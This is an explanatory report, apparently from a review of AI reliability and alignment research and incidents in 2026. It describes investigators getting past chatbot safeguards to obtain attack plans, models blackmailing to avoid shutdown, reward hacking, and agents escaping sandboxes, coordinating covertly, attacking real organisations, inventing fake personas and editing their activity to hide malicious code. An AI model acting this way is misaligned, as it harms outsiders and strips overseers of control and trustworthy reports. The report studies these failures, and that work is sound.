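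Simple hallucinations do seem to be getting rarer in the newest models. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, thinks its weaknesses are now harder to describe and "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He still finds important areas in which it falls well behind people. This fits Epoch's finding that models struggle with judgement.

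It is one expert's impression, though, and people can count only the errors they notice. If one answer in 1,000 contained an invented fact, someone asking 50 questions a day would get one or two in a month, and would recognise them only by checking every answer. Kalai and colleagues proved that any model that answers everything will make some errors of this kind.

### Accuracy and reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what an accuracy score leaves out. Kapoor and Narayanan, both on the Princeton team, have also argued that safety is not a property of the model. The researchers looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants, and found the same four concerns in each field.

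The four dimensions are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, much as in the Princeton comment to NIST. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it gets the same task. Robustness here covers reworded requests, changed data formats and broken tools. Safety means only how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much damage it does when it breaks them. The four dimensions are divided into twelve metrics, each meant to be separate from accuracy.

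Imagine a pharmacy testing two agents on ten kinds of customer request, with five attempts at each. Both agents succeed in 40 of the 50 attempts. Agent A completes eight kinds of request every time and always fails at the other two. Agent B completes every kind of request four times out of five. Applying some of the study's metrics to these invented agents gives very different results:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
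|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Requests completed at least once in five attempts | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Requests completed in all five attempts | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy when customers reword the request | 76% | 60% |
| Prompt robustness | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 95% when right, 20% when wrong | 80% every time |
| Calibration | 0.92 | 1 |
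| Brier score | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The pharmacy could start using Agent A immediately if it sent the two difficult kinds of request to a person, but it would have to check everything Agent B did.

To compute outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and note the share of runs that succeed, p. The score is then:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of [1 − variance of the results ÷ (p × (1 − p))]

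Because each run either succeeds or fails, the formula gives a task a score of 1 if all its runs end the same way, even if they all fail, and the lowest possible score if even one run differs. An agent that succeeds four times in five therefore gets the same consistency score as one that succeeds twice in five, although most customers would notice the difference.

Prompt robustness is an agent's accuracy on reworded requests divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. For Agent B, this is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75.

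The study measures predictability in more than one way because calibration alone can mislead. Agent B's stated confidence is always 80% and it is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the pharmacist decide which orders to check. Agent A's confidence is slightly off, but it separates the successes from the failures. The Brier score accounts for both calibration and this separation. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. Agent B's squared gap is 0.04 when it succeeds and 0.64 when it fails, which averages to 0.16 across all its answers and gives a score of 0.84.

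Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the share of tasks on which it breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that causes catastrophic harm on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks. The researchers think the first agent should not get a high safety score, so they report safety separately from their overall figure, which averages the other three dimensions.

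### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and late 2025, and the newest included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

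Each model attempted every task five times. The team also gave the models five rewordings of each request, changed the format of the data and tools, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. After each task, they asked the model how confident it was. Where a model's settings allowed, they turned off the randomness in its word choice, so that any remaining variation came from elsewhere, such as the load on the provider's servers.

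Over 18 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which can matter if, for example, an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking that the item is in stock. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because more capable models can do a task in more ways.

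The agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. This is an odd weakness in engineering terms, and it is worrying because people word the same question in different ways, including when a parent asks about a child's fever.

Results on predictability were mixed. Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models and was best in Claude models. The models' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. So an agent's confidence can match its average success rate more closely without becoming a better guide to whether a particular answer is right.

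Safety improved most clearly. The newest models broke the rules of the airline simulation less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common failure was getting a charge or refund wrong.

Users of newer models can meet far fewer failures even if the study's robustness score doesn't improve, because the score is a ratio. Suppose an older agent completes 50% of tasks and a newer one 95%, and both lose 15% of their successes when customers reword their requests. Both score 0.85 for robustness, but the older agent fails on 57.5% of reworded tasks and the newer one on about 19%. The lag in reliability matters most to a business that wants to stop having people check the agent's work, because it will need to know which tasks the agent will still fail.

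The models in the study are also a year or more old. The study used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so one task shifts accuracy by nearly four percentage points. Another language model judged whether the agents had broken the rules, and may have missed some violations. The researchers say their tests cover ordinary variation and accidental faults, not attacks.

They argue that metrics like theirs could have given warning of several well-known failures. New York City's business chatbot gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question, which a consistency test should have caught. OpenAI's Operator agent, which a columnist had asked to find cheap eggs, bought some for $31.43 without getting the required confirmation. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database against explicit instructions. Matching a metric to a failure is easier after the event, and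 the team did not run those agents through its tests. But repeating one question ten times takes little effort, and would have revealed the chatbot's inconsistency before the journalists did.

### The GAO's covert tests

An average failure rate is a poor measure of protection against misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after ten attempts would cut that to about 1%, but the person could open another account and continue.

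In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether four of the most widely used AI products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) would help plan an attack. All four did, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public in November. Two produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two for attacks on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours.

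GAO's prompts triggered the safeguards in every case, and the products variously refused, removed information or suspended accounts. GAO got past the safeguards with techniques that it calls common. Investigators then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable. According to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, the experts included a bomb squad commander. Brinsa stresses that the products provided the plans even though their safety systems had detected the danger.

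Wolf and colleagues' theorem on prompts that undo alignment did not settle whether a product's outer defences could stop a determined attacker when training could not. In this investigation those defences, which included account suspensions, slowed the investigators but did not stop them. This is strong evidence against any claim that the safeguards of the time reliably prevented such misuse, since one success is enough to refute it.

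The tests are much weaker evidence about which product is safest. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that GAO randomly assigned the products to two scenarios and labelled them A to D, and that its public summary does not identify them. Even if readers knew the names, each product faced only one scenario, so they could not tell whether a product was weak or its scenario was easy. Four tests that all produced feasible plans also cannot establish a failure rate.

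It is harder to say how much the products would add to a real attacker's abilities. GAO states that the information was not new, and that the products turned it into viable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved properly, researchers would need to give one group a chatbot and another only a search engine, and compare the plans. GAO also warns that the time needed can vary with the topic and the user's experience, so a novice might take much longer than its investigators. Besides a plan, an attack takes materials, skill and the willingness to carry it out.

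These results have no bearing on how often a model will accidentally mislead most users. Misuse endangers people who may never have used a chatbot, and the size of the danger depends on how many malicious users there are and how many of them would have given up without a model's help. Neither number can be measured by testing the model alone.

### Are safeguards getting stronger?

Developers have been working on their safeguards, partly with governments. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that between May and August 2025 OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to test and improve the safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The work focused on preventing biological misuse. OpenAI said it gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic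 said it gave US and UK government researchers access to Claude and to the classifiers it uses to detect attempts to get round its safeguards.

This access lets testers find weaknesses that an outsider might need much longer to discover, and lets developers fix them before release. It also makes the results hard to compare with GAO's, because GAO's investigators had only the access the public has, while testers who can see the defences can study each layer separately.

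In December 2025, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concluded that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. The covert tests a few months later were consistent with that. But a test that records only whether investigators got past the safeguards can miss a large improvement. If they needed ten minutes one year and ten hours the next, the product would fail both times, even though getting past its safeguards took 60 times as long.

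To measure a trend, the same testers, or equally skilled ones, must try the same kinds of request on successive models and record how long they take. GAO's figure of under 12 hours is a single measurement, made before the release of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It is only an upper limit for each product, so one could have been broken in an hour and another in eleven.

The value of the extra hours depends on who is attacking. Ten hours of failed attempts and suspended accounts would probably deter someone acting on impulse, and would give the developer more time to notice. The delay would barely inconvenience a patient group. If that group published a technique that worked on many requests, later attackers could copy it in minutes, until the developer found out and blocked it.

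## Does training for good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Suppose the developer of the medical model finds that it reassures parents too readily about fevers in young babies. The developer writes several thousand conversations in which the model tells the parent to call a doctor, trains the model on them, and confirms that the fault is gone. But people also ask the model about chest pain and mixing medicines, and an agent built on it renews prescriptions. Nobody has written training conversations for most of the requests it will get in these uses.

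If training a model to respond well to fevers in babies also teaches it to take other worrying symptoms seriously, patients with those symptoms are safer too. If it learns only how to reply about fevers in babies, the developer must find and fix every other failure separately, often after patients have come across it. Researchers use the term "generalisation" for trained behaviour carrying over to new situations. A model's trustworthiness depends heavily on how well its training generalises, because people will use it in cases the training didn't cover.

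### Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks the evidence is increasingly encouraging. Much of modern post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls fearing that more reinforcement learning would produce deceptive agents with their own goals. He had grounds for that fear in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot", and most models of that generation would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being shut down. He wrote a worried memo to his colleagues, which he says "didn't age well".

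Leike changed his mind after a run of results from automated audits. In an audit, one language model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model under test into behaving badly. Another model then grades the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude 4 models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better again in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Leike had expected trouble when developers increased reinforcement learning, but these results came while they were doing so. He concludes that simple changes to training are very effective at making models behave better.

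Leike does not think the problem is solved. He describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. That will stop being true if models become much more capable than people. He thinks people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. They can check that model's work because it is in their own field.

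He works for Anthropic, whose models he praises, and the audits are the company's own, though he calls them very imperfect and is frank about its failures. Better audit scores also don't show whether training generalised, because Anthropic could have raised them just as well by finding and patching faults one by one. To check for generalisation, someone has to train a model on one kind of situation and test it on another.

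### What Claude learned from giving advice

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested models on three fictional dilemmas in which an agent could achieve its goal through wrongdoing. In one, the agent reads in company emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could threaten to expose him to stop him. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing 22% of the time, averaged over the three.

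The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. To improve the replies, they instructed the model to think about honesty, rules and human authority while generating them, then deleted that instruction before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation but now explained why, and training on these replies worked far better.

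Another training set consisted of ordinary chats in which a user describes a dilemma and the assistant discusses it with them. The user could get something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The AI faces no such temptation itself, and it has no tools to use or actions to take.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Wrongdoing in the fictional dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
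| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows tie on the test, but the advice set needed only about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit's measures.

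Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Leike cites the near-zero rate "starting with Sonnet 4.5" as a sign of how well simple measures work, but Sonnet 4.5's training on similar dilemmas weakens that example. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

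The team's explanation is that a model with no relevant safety training falls back on what it learned from raw text. On this account, it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and AIs in science fiction often betray people. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The team also trained models on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. Training on a large mixture of the two cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

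In the last step of making the advice set, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely. When the team skipped that step, the rate of wrongdoing went back up to 19%. So training on conversations about ethics does little by itself, and most of the effect comes from the quality of the reasoning in them.

This is good evidence that alignment training can generalise from talking to acting, which is valuable. It is weaker evidence that the training generalises from one moral subject to another, because the advice conversations and the test dilemmas are both about breaking norms and evading oversight. The team also found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived further reinforcement learning, but this further training also aimed to make the model harmless. Long training on coding or sales might reduce the benefits.

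### When the prompt says to sell

Businesses that build products on a language model usually give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the customer doesn't see. In *The Missing Red Line* (2026), Nora Petrova and John Burden of Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, tested whether such instructions could undo good behaviour. They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. In each, the assistant sells a range of products, and those with the highest profit margins could do the customer the most harm. In one, a diabetic asks about a sugary supplement, and in another, an investor considers an unsuitable product.

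Each scenario came in five versions. The system prompt in the neutral version had no commercial aim. The others ranged from helping customers find suitable products to an extreme version that made revenue "the only metric" and forbade caveats that might put a buyer off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the assistant from 1 (protected the customer) to 10 (fully complied with harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden counted 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. With neutral instructions the average score was 1.08, so the models nearly always behaved well. Under the extreme instructions, these were the rates of catastrophic failure:

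| Model | Healthcare | Finance | All five fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 18% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 40% | 28% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 39% | 24% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 32% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 38% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 54% | 45% | 41% |

Some of the failures could have killed someone. Grok 4.1 falsely told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged them from asking a doctor. Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning described a cleaning product as "a dangerous, potentially lethal cocktail", but the model still recommended it. The sales instruction had more influence on its answer than the danger it had identified.

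A model should be more careful when a life is at stake than when it is selling a suitcase, but none of the eight models became significantly more careful as the potential harm grew, and five complied significantly more. Opus 4.5's result means little, because it behaved well at every level and had no room to improve. The rise in the five may be partly due to subject matter, because Petrova and Burden compared different scenarios rather than raising the stakes within one. If the medical scenarios had the highest severity ratings, a model that was merely bad at medicine would appear to ignore severity. But even if compliance only stayed level as the potential harm grew, that would be a problem for a parent asking a pharmacy's chatbot about painkillers.

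The scenarios are artificial. Few pharmacies would list their profit margins in the prompt and forbid all warnings, if only because they could be sued. The pressure levels are also labelled loosely. The cleaning-product prompt counted as moderate, although it made revenue the assistant's sole objective. But milder prompts could also lead to harmful responses. When its instructions only suggested highlighting premium products "when appropriate", Grok 4.1 helped a health influencer promote a supplement to people with type 1 diabetes as a natural alternative to insulin, which they need to survive.

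The study is evidence that safety training failed to generalise in six of the models, which is how it is usually read, but it suggests the opposite for Opus 4.5. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Opus 4.5. Outside researchers tested that model in shops and clinics, without a blackmail plot, and found no catastrophic failures. Petrova and Burden suspect that Anthropic trained it for conflicts between a business and its customers, in which case these situations were less new to it than they seem. Opus 4.5 was also both the judge and the best scorer, which raises a concern about bias, but they found that its scores agreed closely with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.84) and that it favoured its own model family by only 0.01 points.

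GPT-5.2 did almost as well, which supports Leike's view that it was level with Opus 4.5. He had also said that Google's models were improving, but Gemini 3 Pro failed in about a third of cases. Newer or more capable models evidently do not behave well under pressure automatically, because their behaviour depends on what the developer trained for.

### When bad behaviour spreads

Bad behaviour can also carry over to new situations. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were malicious. The researchers called this emergent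 misalignment.

In one control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same flawed code did not have this effect. The model had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant would write such code, and an assistant that secretly sabotages its user differs from one that helps a teacher. This fits a later finding at Anthropic that examples of an assistant resisting temptation taught Claude little unless the replies explained why it resisted.

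Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI looked inside affected models and found patterns of activity associated with villainous characters. They could undo most of the damage with a few hundred examples of good behaviour. This is reassuring about accidents, since a developer who notices the problem can fix it easily, but less so about people who want a malicious model. Leike himself remarks that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as clever.

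Few developers would train a model on sabotage by mistake, but in November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that an ordinary fault in training could cause a similar spread of bad behaviour. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks like those the company really used, and it also became more likely to sabotage safety research and pretend to behave well. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the spread, presumably because cheating with permission does not imply a dishonest character.

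### Reward hacking

This kind of cheating is called reward hacking: scoring well without doing the task. A model rewarded when a program passes a set of tests can write a working program, write one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or change the tests. All three get the same score, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The medical model that learned to soothe parents because raters liked calm replies is a milder example.

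Whether cheating pays depends on the task as well as the grader. Suppose the grader catches 90% of cheats and gives them nothing. If honest work succeeds 60% of the time, it earns six times as much as cheating, and training will favour it. On a much harder task, where honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, cheating earns twice as much. In general, cheating pays when

chance of escaping detection > chance of honest success

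so a grader that was good enough for last year's tasks may be inadequate for harder ones. Developers can deduct points for cheats they catch. With a deduction of one point, the cheating in this example averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and honest work wins again. But the deduction does nothing about the cheats that the grader never notices, and training will go on rewarding those.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, has long worried about this. The method trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he and Geoffrey Hinton argued that such training rewards models for scoring well, when the aim was for them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Field (2026)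 reports in *'Sock puppets'* that they consider the technique a temporary band-aid. Hinton compared people overseeing a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. In the inequality above, the chance of escaping detection rises as models become more intelligent than their graders.

In an interview summarised by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. However, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. This is an expert's judgement about systems that do not exist yet. Still, he identifies a real gap, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge it. They do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating. Nobody has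 shown that training on examples of good reasoning would outweigh the effect of a faulty reward.

### Do newer models do better?

The best results so far come from models that are now about a year old. Opus 4.5 scored zero on both Anthropic's fictional dilemmas and the sales scenarios, and it did better than its predecessors on the broader audits. The problem persists in its successors. In 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. Agents have also misbehaved on real systems outside the laboratory. Christiano noted in a lecture that models can now recognise a test and adjust to it, which makes a good score harder to interpret (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

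Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have become less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team has moved from a long-term project of fully understanding neural networks to immediate safety problems, including attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment deserves weight because it comes from inside the company and is poor advertising for it. But it also supports the work his team wants to do, so he has some reason to stress the difficulty.

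Lindsey and Kutasov may not disagree much. *Teaching Claude Why* tested many training sets and found some that generalised, but the most obvious ones did not. A method can work well on blackmail and sabotage even if most attempts to change a model's character have only local effects. Developers lack a reliable way to predict, before testing, which training will carry over.

Automation may speed up the search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed training methods, tried them on a model and kept what raised its scores on safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers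 who had up to eight hours each. Leike hoped for this kind of help, but all ten faults already had public tests. Anthropic also cautioned that the audits measure real misbehaviour only indirectly, and that nobody had checked whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

People who disagree sharply about future AI models can still agree about current ones. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about later ones. Leike's optimism depends on people being able to read and check alignment research done by AI. A reader of his essay replied that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes. A thousand automated researchers built from one model would tend to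 make the same mistakes, including small errors of judgement hidden in code and charts that nobody has time to check.

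## What did models do when they reached real systems in 2026?

Developers test how well their models can break into computers, partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In a common test called capture the flag, the tester hides secret data on a practice network and tells the model to retrieve it. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic left the practice networks and attacked real companies and people. The blackmail and sales experiments had only fictional victims, so these incidents are better evidence of what agents will do when someone can get hurt.

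### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 very difficult hacking tasks. The models ran as agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its customers from using its models for hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents used previously unknown software flaws to get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

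OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to communicate. During training in May, one of them left a note on a shared software service asking others for a missing file. Agents then used the service as a message board to trade discoveries and divide up work. One agent hesitated because its task did not cover attacking an outside company. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part.

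The attack did not help the agents cheat, because most of them had already worked out the right answers from public code. They kept going because they wrongly believed OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found the answers.

OpenAI blames reward hacking and persistence, among other things. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Honest work on an impossible task gets no reward, so a model can expect more reward from cheating if there is any chance it will go undetected. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the model's training runs, and that training had reinforced this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that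 were open to cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies. The same model had behaved far less badly before that training.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also entered four accounts on other services, using passwords exposed online. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day and made its role public on 21 July. But one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, almost eight weeks before the alarm. The agents also caused an outage in early July, but the managers who handled it did not understand what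 was going on.

### Claude in other companies' systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. It found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All six took place in test environments run by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret data.

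The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Each time it recognised that the company was real, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped piece of software to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Mythos 5 used to get into more of its systems. The model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
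- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found these cases within a day of starting to look, although the earliest dated from April. By the end of July it had managed to reach two organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had been misled about the internet. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, a research model, had stopped. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this after its researchers reran the models from partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that the internet was real, unless that evidence was unambiguous. The research model usually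 went on attacking in the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Opus 4.7 did better and was much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The September account deserves more weight than the July one because it is based on experiments and is less flattering to the company. The September account also included a fourth break-in, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

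### The UK test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times, using seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

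In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used what it had left. Nobody had given the agents instructions for or against deceiving people. A faulty prompt sometimes made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

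The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In September, Anthropic had stressed that in its own four incidents Claude acted alone and did not hide evidence. That reassurance did not cover the UK test, which Anthropic had not yet analysed.

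### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examined whether the model had simply mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack with simulated tools (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary of its work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four pieces added, the model usually responded, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. With all 16, it still attacked every time. The researchers then added a section headed "DO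 NOT ATTACK", after which the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Evidence that the target was real therefore changed what Mythos 5 said about the attack but not whether it attacked, while an explicit prohibition usually stopped it. Explicit prohibitions are therefore useful in an agent's instructions, but a well-aligned model would not have needed one. The result also qualifies Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training Claude to give good advice improved its conduct, because Mythos 5 judged the attack correctly when questioned and went ahead anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to test this.

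They call the model's errors "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue its task.

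The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
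| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. When Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's upload of malicious software, it found the same trend but higher rates. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of those runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. Since the same model can score 1% in one simulation and 30% in another, the trend is better established than any single rate.

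Even the trend may not reflect better alignment. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models suspected this much more often, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it stated, correctly, that its tools were returning made-up results. GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring either, because difficulty mostly held it back, and OpenAI's more capable models attacked more.

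### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

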